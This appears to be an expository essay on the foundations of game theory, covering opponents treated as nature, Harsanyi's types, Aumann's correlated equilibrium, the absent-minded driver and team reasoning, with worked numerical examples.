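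Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players maximise expected utility, both know that they do, both know that they know it, and so on. Sugden asks whether Ann can coherently hold this view of Bob while treating his acts as states of nature. He points out that the combination does not strictly fit Savage's axioms, since Savage described states without mentioning the agent's options. Describing the "state" in which Bob shows heads in this game requires describing the game, including Ann's options.

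Sugden contrasts predicting Bob's choice with forecasting rain in Norwich ten days ahead. Meteorologists may disagree about the rain, but each can explain a forecast by citing climate records, air pressure and a theory of how weather develops. If all Ann knows about Bob is that he is rational, she has to predict his act from his credences about her. Those depend on what he thinks her credences about him are, and so on without end, so she never reaches a reason to assign one probability rather than another. Sugden concludes that it is "a fundamental error" to treat a rational opponent's acts as states of nature.

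His argument is strongest when Ann knows nothing else about her opponent. It is weaker if she has played Bob two hundred times, because she then also has a record of what he did.

### The exchange of 1982

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed that a player should rely on evidence of this kind. On their view, Ann should form credences about what Bob will do and then maximise her expected utility, like anyone else facing uncertainty. As Levi summarises their reasoning in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), no principle of Bayesian rationality specifies what Ann's credences about Bob should be, and whether he is rational is an empirical question, as are his goals and beliefs.

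Kadane and Larkey accepted that treating other players as part of nature makes some of game theory's usual distinctions look unimportant, such as whether a game has two players or many and whether one player's gain is another's loss. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly matters more, as one would expect, because repeated meetings give a player a record from which to predict the others' choices, much as a forecaster uses records of past weather.

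Rational players might also fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

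The value of this information depends on the game. Suppose Bob could also refuse to show a coin and forfeit two pennies. A rational Bob would never refuse, since showing a coin costs him at most one penny, so Ann can rule this out even if they have never met. But his rationality does not help her choose between heads and tails, because either choice could be rational for either player. Bob could show heads because he expects tails from Ann, and she could show tails because she expects tails from him. He could show tails because he expects heads from her, and she could show heads because she expects heads from him, which is the choice we started with. The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently called strategies that can be justified in this way "rationalisable" in 1984.

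Ann's credence of 0.7 is therefore compatible with Bob's being rational, since he may misjudge what she believes. It is ruled out only if he can also tell what she believes. Harsanyi's information excludes foolish options, but deriving a credence of one half requires a further assumption about how well the players can judge each other's beliefs.

Common knowledge of rationality can also rule out moves that the analysis needs to consider. In the centipede game, which Sugden discusses, Ann can stop at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that a bank gives Bob £10. Bob can then stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives Ann £10. If he pays, Ann can stop or pay a final £1 so that Bob gets another £10. She would gain nothing by making that last payment, so Bob has no reason to pay, and Ann should therefore stop at once, even though one payment each would have left them both £9 better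 off. But to show that stopping is her best choice, we need to know what Bob would do if she paid. He would have seen her do something he knew a rational Ann would never do, and the assumptions give no basis for predicting his response.

Spohn denied that agents have credences about their own acts, but his view of credences about other people's acts was close to Kadane and Larkey's. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, counts the possible acts of other players as parts of the possible states of the world. He says that people often treat one another like the traffic or the weather, forming definite expectations without further thought. For Spohn, game theory begins when Ann tries to work out what Bob wants and believes, assuming that he acts rationally. Game theory is then the special case of decision theory that deals with agents who use decision theory to understand others.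 On this view, Ann can treat Bob as part of nature when she steps around him in the kitchen and as a player when she sits down opposite him, because the difference lies in how she reasons about him.

### Nature assigns the costs

Ann may also be unsure what Bob wants. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) deals with players who do not know each other's payoffs, such as competing firms that do not know each other's costs. If Ann and Bob run rival fruit stalls, Ann's best price depends on what she thinks Bob's costs are, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he believes about her beliefs, and so on without end.

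Harsanyi's solution was to replace this game with one that starts with a lottery. The modeller first lists each player's possible types. A type contains everything relevant that the player knows and the others may not, including payoffs, resources and beliefs. Nature then draws a type for each player from a single probability distribution, the common prior, which all the players know. Here is a possible prior for the two stalls:

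| | Bob's costs are low | Bob's costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's costs are low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ann's costs are high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Next, each player learns their own type, but not the other's, and revises the prior by Bayes's rule. If Ann finds that her costs are high, her credence that Bob's are also high becomes 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. She can also work out that Bob is 80% confident her costs are high if his are high, and 20% confident if his are low. The same four numbers determine every further level of belief about belief, so the players no longer face an endless chain.

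Finally, the players choose. A strategy must now specify an act for each type, for example "cut prices if my costs are low and hold them if my costs are high". Suppose a stallholder with low costs always earns more by cutting. One with high costs earns £40 a day by cutting, whatever the rival does, and by holding earns £100 if the rival also holds and nothing if the rival cuts. If Bob follows the plan and Ann's costs are high, holding gives her an expected 0.8 × £100 = £80, which is more than the £40 from cutting, so she should follow the plan too. The same is true for Bob, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium. Ann's plan must include what she would do with low costs, even though she knows her costs are high, because Bob doesn't know which they are and has to allow for both.

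Harsanyi's construction treats much of what makes up a player as part of nature. He wrote that a type can represent a player's "physical, social, and psychological attributes". Ann's costs, her attitude to risk and her opinion of Bob all become results of a chance move, like a hand of cards. As a player, she only chooses a plan for each set of attributes she could have had. Skinner also traced people's attributes to causes outside them, but he meant their actual history rather than a hypothetical lottery like Harsanyi's.

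Harsanyi treated what a player can do as a matter of payoffs. Suppose Ann does not know whether Bob's van is working, so she does not know whether he can deliver fruit. The modeller can assume that Bob always has the option to deliver, but that the type with a broken van would get such a low payoff from delivering that he would never choose it. This gives the same predictions as removing the option, so the model does not distinguish what Bob cannot do from what he would never want to do.

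Taken literally, this means that Ann exists for a moment before she finds out what she is like. Harsanyi called this assumption unrealistic. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested an alternative in which every type is a separate player. The two stalls then have four players, and a lottery decides which two of them will trade. Each player knows their own costs from the start, but two of the four are fictitious. Harsanyi considered the two versions essentially equivalent.

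Harsanyi's lottery requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with a single prior. If neither Ann nor Bob has any private evidence about the weather, no common prior can give Ann a credence of 0.6 in rain and Bob a credence of 0.4. Harsanyi acknowledged that such "inconsistent" games were possible, and Selten's version can represent them.

### When your own act is part of the state

Harsanyi's lottery determines what Bob is like, such as his costs, but leaves his choice to him. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the mathematician Robert Aumann also included the players' choices in the states of the world, so being unsure what Bob will do is the same kind of uncertainty as being unsure about his costs. Each state specifies what every player does, including the player whose beliefs we are considering.

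Aumann's theorem concerns correlated equilibrium, a solution he had introduced in 1974. Suppose Ann and Bob are arguing about where to go on holiday. Each can give way or insist. If both give way, they find a compromise, and if both insist, they stay at home. The payoffs are those of Aumann's own example:

| | Bob gives way | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives way | 6 each | Ann 2, Bob 7 |
| Ann insists | Ann 7, Bob 2 | 0 each |

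A friend offers to help with three cards, marked "both give way", "only Ann insists" and "only Bob insists". The friend draws one at random and privately tells each of them only their own part. If Ann hears "insist", she knows that Bob heard "give way", so insisting gets her 7 instead of 6. If she hears "give way", Bob is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Giving way is then worth (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 to her and insisting is worth (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5, so she should follow that instruction too. The same goes for Bob. This is a correlated equilibrium, because neither can gain by departing from an instruction as long as the other follows theirs. Each can expect (6 + 7 + 2) ÷ 3 = 5, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium where they choose randomly and independently.

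Aumann's model replaces the friend and the cards with three states of the world, and in each state Ann and Bob act on what they know. Aumann assumed that the players have a common prior, that each knows their own act, and that in every state each player's act maximises expected payoff given what that player knows. He proved that the probabilities of the different combinations of acts must then form a correlated equilibrium.

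Players do not have to choose at random. In matching pennies, Ann knows which side she will show, and the probability of one half describes Bob's uncertainty about her choice. The acts of separate people can also be correlated without collusion. In Aumann's example, an observer knows that two people went to the same business school, but not what the school teaches. The observer may expect them to act alike without knowing what they will do.

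The model conflicts with Levi and Spohn's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, because before the friend draws a card, Ann assigns a probability of ⅔ to her own giving way. It also seems odd for Ann's credence about Bob to depend on her own action.

Aumann replied that the model "describes the point of view of an outside observer". The observer does not know what Ann will choose, so the state has to include her choice, but she can still choose as she likes. She learns about Bob from the information that led to her choice, such as the friend's instruction, and not from the choice itself.

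This reply works for Ann's own decision, which needs only conditional credences and no credence in her own act. She has to believe that Bob is equally likely to insist or give way if she has reason to give way, and that he will give way if she has reason to insist. But Bob has matching credences about her, and only one distribution fits both sets. It gives each card a probability of one third. If Ann knows both sets of credences and accepts that they come from one prior, she can calculate that she will give way with probability ⅔. Someone who agrees with Levi would have to maintain that this is an observer's opinion of Ann, which she can know but cannot adopt while she is deciding.

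The theorem's weak point is then the common prior, the assumption that Ann and Bob share the observer's probabilities. Aumann argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. If so, Ann and Bob can disagree about the rain only because they have seen or heard different things. Sugden objects that rational people may hold different beliefs on the same evidence, as Savage thought. Aumann's argument needs Hedden's strong claim that each body of evidence supports a single set of beliefs.

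Sugden also considers a variant of matching pennies in which the winner receives 2 from a bank if Ann shows heads and 1 if she shows tails, and the loser receives nothing. In equilibrium, each player has a credence of one third that the other will show heads. Neither has any reason to prefer one side, so something else must decide the choice, presumably a psychological impulse. Aumann's assumptions then imply that both players believe the impulse towards heads has a probability of exactly one third. Sugden finds it astounding that anyone could deduce this without premises about psychology.

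If players may have different priors, however, the theory predicts very little. In another of Aumann's examples, a zero-sum game, one player gains 1 if both play cautiously. With different priors, both can rationally abandon caution, each expecting to win 3 from the other. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, likewise find that common knowledge of rationality alone implies only that players choose from a version of the rationalisable strategies, which in matching pennies include every strategy.

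Some critics therefore doubt that Aumann's conclusion follows from Bayesian rationality. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds Aumann's defence of the common prior purely formal. According to *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, the priors are a mathematical artefact, and the models really represent people already committed to playing an equilibrium. The assumption seems most plausible where people share a source of expectations. Hédoin reports the economist Herbert Gintis's suggestion that social norms, like the friend with the cards, signal to each person what to do.

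The assumption of common knowledge is easier to relax. *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2012) extends Aumann's theorem to players who believe only with some minimum probability that the others are rational, and still obtains a restricted form of correlated equilibrium. This partly accommodates Kadane and Larkey's position, since Ann can allow for some chance that Bob will act irrationally.

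### Measuring what Ann expects of Bob

Game theorists often support their models by citing Savage's derivation of credences from preferences among acts. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, showed that two of Savage's less controversial axioms conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. The ordering axiom requires an agent to rank all acts consistently, and the dominance axiom requires the agent to prefer an act whose consequences are better in every state. Mariotti traced the conflict to the division of the world into acts and states of nature.

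A conflict of this kind can arise in matching pennies. To find out how likely Ann thinks Bob is to show heads, we might offer her a choice between showing heads and paying half a penny. If her credence is one half, showing heads is worth nothing on average, which is better than paying. But when Bob learns that she can no longer show tails, he will show tails himself, because he wins if she shows heads and his choice makes no difference if she pays. Ann should therefore pay. If we let her choose between showing tails and paying instead, Bob will show heads, and she should again pay.

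So Ann appears to prefer losing half a penny to showing heads, and also to showing tails. No credence about Bob could produce both preferences, because at any credence at least one of the two options is worth zero or more. At a credence of 0.7, for example, heads is worth 0.4 and tails −0.4. The measurement fails because each question changed the game. Taking away one of Ann's options gives Bob a reason to act differently, whereas it has no effect on the weather.

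Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* defends Bayesian game theory with a thought experiment that the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested. It adds an exact copy of Ann who watches the game and can bet on what Bob will do, but whose bets don't affect anybody else's payoff. Bob has no reason to react to the bets, so we can vary them freely and work out the copy's credences by Savage's method. Since the copy is just like Ann, these credences are also hers, and she should use them to maximise expected utility.

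This solves the problem of Bob's reactions, but it takes the theory further from real choices because the decisions belong to someone who does not exist. Like Aumann's observer, the copy is outside the game. Both defences keep the other players' acts among the states of nature by attributing the beliefs to an outsider.

A defender could instead give up the derivation. Spohn argued that the theory should start from credences and utilities, much as physicists start from masses and forces and do not say that bodies move only as if they had mass. On that view, Mariotti's result removes one justification for treating players as Bayesian agents but does not show that they lack credences about one another. Mariotti's later essay, *Decisions in games* (1997), is compatible with part of this view. In it, Mariotti doubts that Savage's axioms can support Bayesian game theory and finds other foundations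 for game theory at least as convincing. If game theorists use the Bayesian version at all, Mariotti prefers its simpler forms to the more sophisticated ones.

### A rival, a parking warden and a fox

The best choice in a model can depend on whether the modeller treats another person as a player or as part of Nature. Suppose Ann is considering cutting prices at her fruit stall. She would gain £50 a week if Bob kept his prices up, but lose £20 if he cut his too. Bob's prices have been low in 30% of past weeks. If she treats him as part of Nature, the cut is worth 0.7 × £50 − 0.3 × £20 = £29 a week, so she should make it. If Bob is a player who does better by matching her cut than by losing customers, he will match it and she will lose £20, so she should keep her prices up. The record of his past prices, even if accurate, doesn't show how he would respond to her cut.

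The difference also matters to rule-makers. Suppose a parking ticket costs £4 and the fine for not having one is £40. A warden checks the car park on 10% of days, and Bob parks without a ticket on 20% of days. The council then triples the fine to £120. If the chance of a check stays fixed at 10%, Bob's expected fine for each day without a ticket rises from £4 to £12, and he should buy a ticket every day.

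Now suppose the warden is a player who values the effort of a check at £2 and catching an offender at £10. If Bob always bought a ticket, the warden would have no reason to check, and then Bob would have no reason to buy one. In equilibrium, the warden checks just often enough for the expected fine to equal the £4 price of a ticket, which makes Bob indifferent between buying one and not. With the higher fine, this takes only one check in 30 days instead of one in ten. Bob still parks without a ticket on 20% of days, because at that rate the warden's expected gain from a check (0.2 × £10) equals the £2 of effort. In this model, tripling the fine reduces checks but not offending, while halving the effort of a check would halve offending.

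The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that analysts often overlook this kind of response. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man who had only nature to deal with. But if the council fixes the rota a year in advance, a warden may be more like the weather until the next rota, and the higher fine should deter Bob until then. The result also depends on what the warden wants. If wardens kept a share of the fines, a higher fine would make checking more worthwhile, and Bob would offend less.

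An animal can be a player too. Suppose a fox raids Ann's east henhouse on 70% of nights and her west henhouse on the rest, and she can guard only one. If the fox is part of Nature, she should guard the east one every night and can expect to scare the fox off on 70% of them. But a fox that keeps meeting her there may start going west. She then does better to guard each henhouse half the time, unpredictably, as in matching pennies. Skinner could explain the fox's switch without giving it a theory of what Ann believes, because it would find food at the unguarded henhouse and so go there more often. Ann should treat the fox as a player if it learns within a few nights, but she can keep guarding the east henhouse if it takes years to change its habits.

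## Game theory: when one player is several agents, and several people one player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern classed bridge as a two-player game, although four people play it. Partners win and lose together, so a modeller can give each pair a single payoff and count it as one player. A player in game theory must have strategies and payoffs, but need not be a single person.

### A player that forgets

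The pair is an unusual player because it knows different things at different moments. When Ann bids, it sees her thirteen cards but not Bob's, and on Bob's turn it sees his cards but knows only what Ann's bid revealed about hers.

Game theorists describe such gaps with information sets, which are groups of points in a game that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines perfect recall by listing, for each point at which a player chooses, the information sets the player has passed through and the action it took at each. The player has perfect recall if all the points in any one information set have the same list. Such a player never loses anything it once knew about the game, including its own moves. Ann has perfect recall if her memory is good, but the pair does not, because when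 Bob bids it can no longer distinguish the deals in which Ann holds four aces from those in which she holds none.

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws a complete plan at random before the game and then follows it. With a behavioural strategy, it randomises separately at each information set it reaches. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results either way. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends this result to games with a continuous range of acts and also proves the converse, that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent only if the player has perfect recall.

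Teammates who randomize separately can do worse than teammates who randomize together. Suppose Ann and Bob each hide a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's, and an opponent calls heads or tails. The pair wins if their coins match and the opponent calls the opposite side. If they toss one coin in private beforehand and both show the side it lands on, their coins always match and the opponent calls wrongly half the time, so they win half their games. If they each toss a coin during the game instead, their coins match only half the time and they win a quarter. No other choice of separate probabilities guarantees them more. But if Ann hides both coins herself, she can toss the first and set the second to match. She then wins half her games without planning beforehand, because she remembers how she placed the first coin.

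In this game the pair forgets only its own act, and Bob can work out what Ann did from the plan they agreed. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that a player can behave as if it had perfect recall when its information satisfies A-loss, which requires, roughly, that everything the player forgets can be traced to losing track of its own acts. A bridge pair also forgets cards, and Bob can't work those out from any plan agreed beforehand because they came from the shuffle.

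The laws of bridge limit the pair further by requiring partners to disclose their bidding agreements to their opponents. Ann and Bob therefore may not secretly draw a new system at random before each hand, as they did with the coin. This is a good reason for a modeller to treat them as two agents, even though they share one payoff.

### An agent for every decision

Piccione and Rubinstein report that in 1957 the mathematician John Isbell suggested interpreting a forgetful player as an organisation whose agents have the same interests but act on different occasions. The organisation "forgets" when its agents cannot communicate, or when it has to keep their instructions simple.

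Reinhard Selten applied a similar division to every player in 1975, whether or not the player forgets. In the agent form of a game, each information set gets its own agent, and all the agents of one player receive that player's payoff. Selten wanted to allow for small, independent mistakes at each decision, which is easier if a separate agent makes each decision. Kuhn had already mentioned such agents, but only as an aid to interpretation. Heymann and colleagues start from agents, specifying what each can do and know, and then group them into players. In their examples, Alice and Bob can belong to one player or to two, and the description of who knows what is the same either way.

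Dividing a single person into several agents is harmless if the person has perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that a plan is then optimal as long as the person could not do better, at any decision, by changing that one act alone. With imperfect recall, a bad plan can pass this test. Suppose Ann leaves her keys on the hook or in the drawer each night and has forgotten by morning which she chose. Looking in the right place saves her two minutes if the keys are on the hook and one minute if they are in the drawer, and looking in the wrong place saves nothing. If she planned both acts together, she would use the hook. But if she always uses the drawer, the evening agent and the morning agent face a coordination problem, because neither can do better by switching to the hook unless the other switches too.

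Ann's two agents want the same thing, but in 1956 the economist Robert Strotz studied planners whose preferences change over time. Suppose Ann has to clean the henhouse by Saturday. The job's unpleasantness is 3 on Thursday, 5 on Friday and 8 on Saturday, and on any day she counts the unpleasantness of later days at half its value. On Thursday, cleaning at once rates 3 and waiting until Friday seems to rate only 2.5, so she waits. On Friday, cleaning at once rates 5 and waiting seems to rate 4, so she waits again and has to do the job on Saturday, when it is most unpleasant.

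A planner who foresees this will treat Friday's choice as a fact about the world. Ann knows on Thursday that if she leaves the job, it will wait until Saturday, which feels like a burden of 4, so she cleans the henhouse now, for a burden of 3. Strotz called this consistent planning. His other remedy was precommitment. If Ann could make Friday's cleaning certain, for example by promising to pay Bob a large sum if she fails, she would do so, because on Thursday, cleaning on Friday feels like a burden of only 2.5.

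Levi, who treated a person's later choices as things to predict, drew the boundary in the same place. For Strotz, the boundary can move. Friday's Ann is part of the environment of Thursday's Ann only while Thursday's Ann cannot bind her. If Thursday's Ann makes a promise with a large enough penalty for breaking it, she regains control of Friday's act.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known problem, Ann's preferences stay the same throughout, but it is unclear how many decisions she controls. She is in a bar, planning her drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If she passes both, she will have to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and Ann knows that when she reaches one she will not remember whether she has already passed another. Both exits therefore belong to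 one information set, so she cannot plan to do different things at them.

Without randomising, her best plan is to continue at every exit and end up at the motel. But when she reaches an exit while following this plan, she is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 she gets at the motel. Then she notices that if she reasons like this at every exit, she would have left at the first. She must therefore be at the first exit now, and should continue.

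Allowing her to randomise makes the numbers less extreme, though the conflict remains. Suppose she continues with probability *p* at any exit she reaches. She gets home if she continues once and then leaves, and reaches the motel if she continues twice, so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Her expected payoff is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In 90 trips with this plan, she would on average leave at the first exit 30 times, get home 20 times and reach the motel 40 times, for a total payoff of 120.

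On those 90 trips, Ann would reach the first exit 90 times and the second 60 times. When she finds herself at an exit, it therefore seems reasonable for her to have a credence of 90 ÷ 150, or 3/5, that it is the first. If she now reconsiders *p*, and assumes that her new choice will also apply at any exit still to come, its value is

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

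This is highest, at 1.8, when *p* is 1/3, but only 1.6 if she keeps to 2/3. She wants to abandon the best plan even though her tastes have not changed and she always knew she would reach an exit.

Ann would revise the new plan too. If she continued only a third of the time, she would reach the second exit less often, so her credence that she was at the first would rise to 3/4. She would then prefer to continue with probability ½. The only plan she would not want to revise at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 a trip, less than the 1.33 she could expect from the plan she made in the bar.

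Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there is any inconsistency. In their view, Ann controls only what she does at the exit where she is, and should treat her choice at the other exit as fixed, while recognising that the same reasoning applies there. Suppose she continues at the other exit with probability 2/3. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues, she can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same, she has no reason to depart from her plan.

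She also has no reason, at the exit, to choose 2/3 over any other probability, because exiting and driving on are worth the same. The 2/3 comes from the requirement that her choices at the two exits match, or from the plan she made in the bar. If Ann controlled only the present exit and had never made a plan, she would have to work out what her other self was doing before she could calculate what either act was worth.

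Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Aumann, Hart and Perry had ridiculed the idea that a driver could control what happens at an exit where she isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change of mind now tells her nothing about what she will do in identical circumstances a few miles on. They thought it reasonable to assume either that her action at the other exit would change too or that it would stay the same, and that the usual description of a game does not determine which to assume. They also noted that the problem does not fit Savage's model, in which states must be independent of acts. Whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what she does at the first, so "this is the second exit" cannot be such a state.

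Part of the puzzle has nothing to do with control. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry imagine somebody who only sits in such a car, which leaves at each exit with probability ½. Before the trip, the passenger's probability of passing both exits is ¼. At an exit it is ⅓, although the passenger has learned nothing new. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits is therefore worth buying at an exit but not at the start. A passenger who buys at every exit makes $5 a trip on average, because they hold two tickets on the trips that might win and only one on those that end at the first exit.

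The driver's figure of 1.6 has a similar source. It is her average payoff over the 150 times she reaches an exit, which counts every trip past the first exit twice. Her average over the 90 trips is still 4/3. The rise from 4/3 to 1.6 is therefore not evidence that her prospects have improved, and she should be wary of using the higher figure to choose a plan.

Other responses treat Ann as several agents. Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a modeller should never put two decisions on the same route into one information set. In his version there are two agents, chance determines which of them meets the first exit, and each takes the other's choice as given. If both must follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is the original plan of continuing with probability 2/3. But if they can behave differently, one could always leave and the other always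 continue. They would then get home whenever the one who continues comes first, for an average payoff of 2. Ann could never achieve this because she cannot tell which of the two agents she is, so dividing her into agents removes the paradox but also expands what she can do.

Wei Dai (2009), in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asked why Ann should not remember or recompute the plan at each exit and carry it out. Dai noted that treating the other exit as fixed gives no answer if Ann cannot randomise, because she should then do the opposite of whatever she would do at the other exit. Yet the best plan is clearly to continue and sleep at the motel. On this view the agent is a single policy that operates at both exits, much as functional decision theory treats a procedure that runs in two places.

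That seems the best advice for anyone who can stick to a plan. It does not show that someone who has lost the plan is irrational to think about where they are. The agreement between planning and acting is also less general than the driver's case suggests. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board allows for lopsided forgetting. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit but be unable to tell at the second which exit it is. With information of this general kind, Board constructs a case in which the best plan is not the best choice at the moment of acting.

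### What should we do?

Ann in the evening, who uses the drawer, and Ann in the morning, who looks there, are playing a game that economists call Hi-Lo. In the two-person version, which is very easy, Ann and Bob each choose High or Low without communicating.

| | Bob chooses High | Bob chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 2 each | 0 each |
| Ann chooses Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Clearly both should choose High, but the standard theory cannot explain why. Ann should choose High if her credence that Bob will do so is above one third, since at one third the two options have equal expected payoffs (2 × ⅓ = 1 × ⅔). As in matching pennies, knowing that Bob is rational does not tell her what that credence should be. If each expects the other to choose Low, then Low is the best reply for both, and neither has made a mistake. The game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which both choose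 Low, as well as one in which both choose High.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" A person who reasons as a member of a team looks for the combination of acts that is best for the team, then does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best of the four combinations is for both players to choose High, and Ann can identify it without first predicting what Bob will do. This team exists only in how its members reason, whereas List and Pettit's group agents depend on procedures for keeping their judgements consistent.

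Bacharach and Sugden differed over when people should think like this. For Bacharach, it depends on how a person sees the situation. Ann may see the problem as one for "us" because she and Bob plainly share an interest, and she then asks what the team should do. Sugden put more weight on assurance. In his view, Ann has reason to play her part only if she has reason to believe that Bob will reason in the same way. The philosopher Natalie Gold, who worked on team reasoning with Sugden, also applied it to one person at different times. On her account, Ann on Thursday and Ann on Friday can ask what would be best for Ann over the whole week.

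Team reasoning can also recommend acts that are not best replies. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide whether to help clean the kitchen. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets −2 and the other gets 3. Each does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But the team does best if both help, so team reasoning recommends that each of them help.

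Bacharach allowed for the chance that some members would fail to reason as a team. Let *w* be the probability that each member reasons as a team, independently of the other, and suppose that anyone who doesn't leaves the kitchen dirty. If team reasoners help, the average payoff per person is 2 with probability *w*², ½ with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and 1 with probability (1 − *w*)². The expected value is 1 − *w* + 2*w*², which exceeds the payoff of 1 from a dirty kitchen only if *w* is above one half. If *w* is lower, the team does better if its members don't help, because a helper would too often be left scrubbing alone.

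### People who try to match

Experiments show that people coordinate far better than the theory of best replies can explain. In an informal test that the economist Thomas Schelling reported in 1960, 36 of 42 people chose heads when they had to name the same side of a coin as a partner they could not talk to. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden asked two groups of people to name things, and told only one group to try to match a partner. When asked for any day of the year, 44% of that group named 25 December, compared with about 6% of the other group.

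This result fits team reasoning, because "name the most distinctive date" is a good rule for a pair to follow. It also fits a simpler explanation based on beliefs. If Ann thinks Bob is slightly more likely to name Christmas than any other day, she should name it too. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and the same three economists tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They used lists in which the odd one out was not the option people would pick for themselves or expect others to pick. An experiment in Amsterdam strongly favoured team reasoning, while one in Nottingham favoured the explanation based on beliefs.

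Team feeling also seems to be fragile. In a 2008 study, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich paid pairs of people if both chose the same letter, X or Y. When a match earned each person $5, 76% chose X, so two people drawn at random would match 64% of the time. When one partner got an extra 10 cents for matching on X and the other got it for matching on Y, most people chose the letter that favoured their partner, and the chance of a match fell to 38%. When the difference was a dollar, most chose the letter that favoured themselves, and the chance was 46%. Everyone would have done better to ignore the difference and choose X, as they presumably would have if they had reasoned as a team.

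Preferences alone cannot replace team reasoning in Hi-Lo, though a sceptic may think that ordinary preferences or beliefs always can. If Ann cares about Bob's payoff as much as her own, both High is worth 4 to her and both Low is worth 2, so she faces the same game with bigger numbers. In the kitchen, the same concern makes both helping worth 4, neither helping worth 2, and one helping worth 1. Ann now wants to help if Bob helps, but not if he doesn't, so the prisoner's dilemma has become another coordination problem.

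Beliefs explain behaviour better in Hi-Lo. If Ann thinks Bob is choosing at random, High is worth 1 to her and Low is worth ½, so she chooses High. If Bob thinks she reasons this way, he chooses High too. The weakness of this explanation is that it has to start with somebody imagining a partner who chooses thoughtlessly. It also cannot explain why a selfish person would clean the kitchen, because no belief about Bob makes helping the better choice.

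Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose found in 2008 that most people chose the strategy that was best for the pair, even in games where the pair's best outcome was not an equilibrium. Beliefs alone would not explain this, though beliefs combined with some concern for the other player might. The sceptic can therefore account for most of the evidence by combining explanations. Team reasoning explains the same evidence with one idea, but it also requires an explanation of when people think as a team, and the ten-cent experiment suggests that this will be complicated.

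In *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, Brown (2019) objects that both team agency and concern for others change the players' preferences, and so change the game. Brown keeps individuals who maximise their own payoffs but has them treat the game as a problem for "each of us". In a game between Ann and Bob, Ann forms a probability for Bob's act and a conjecture about the probability he gives to hers. She combines the two into probabilities for the joint outcomes, rather than looking for a best reply to a choice she takes as fixed. Brown concludes that High is the only rational choice in Hi-Lo and that cooperating can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma.

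Brown's objection seems too strong against a version of team reasoning that keeps the payoffs and changes only the question. But Brown does identify something that team theorists leave unclear. If Ann asks what would be best for us, she needs a ranking of outcomes for "us". In Hi-Lo this is easy, because she and Bob rank the outcomes the same way. When they disagree about where to go on holiday, the team has no ranking until somebody decides how to weigh Ann's wishes against Bob's.

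### Players that never choose

Evolutionary game theory explains behaviour without asking what a player should do. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In their approach, payoffs measure reproductive success, and a strategy is an inherited way of behaving. Successful strategies become more common because the animals that follow them leave more offspring. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost the whole population follows it, no rare alternative can spread.

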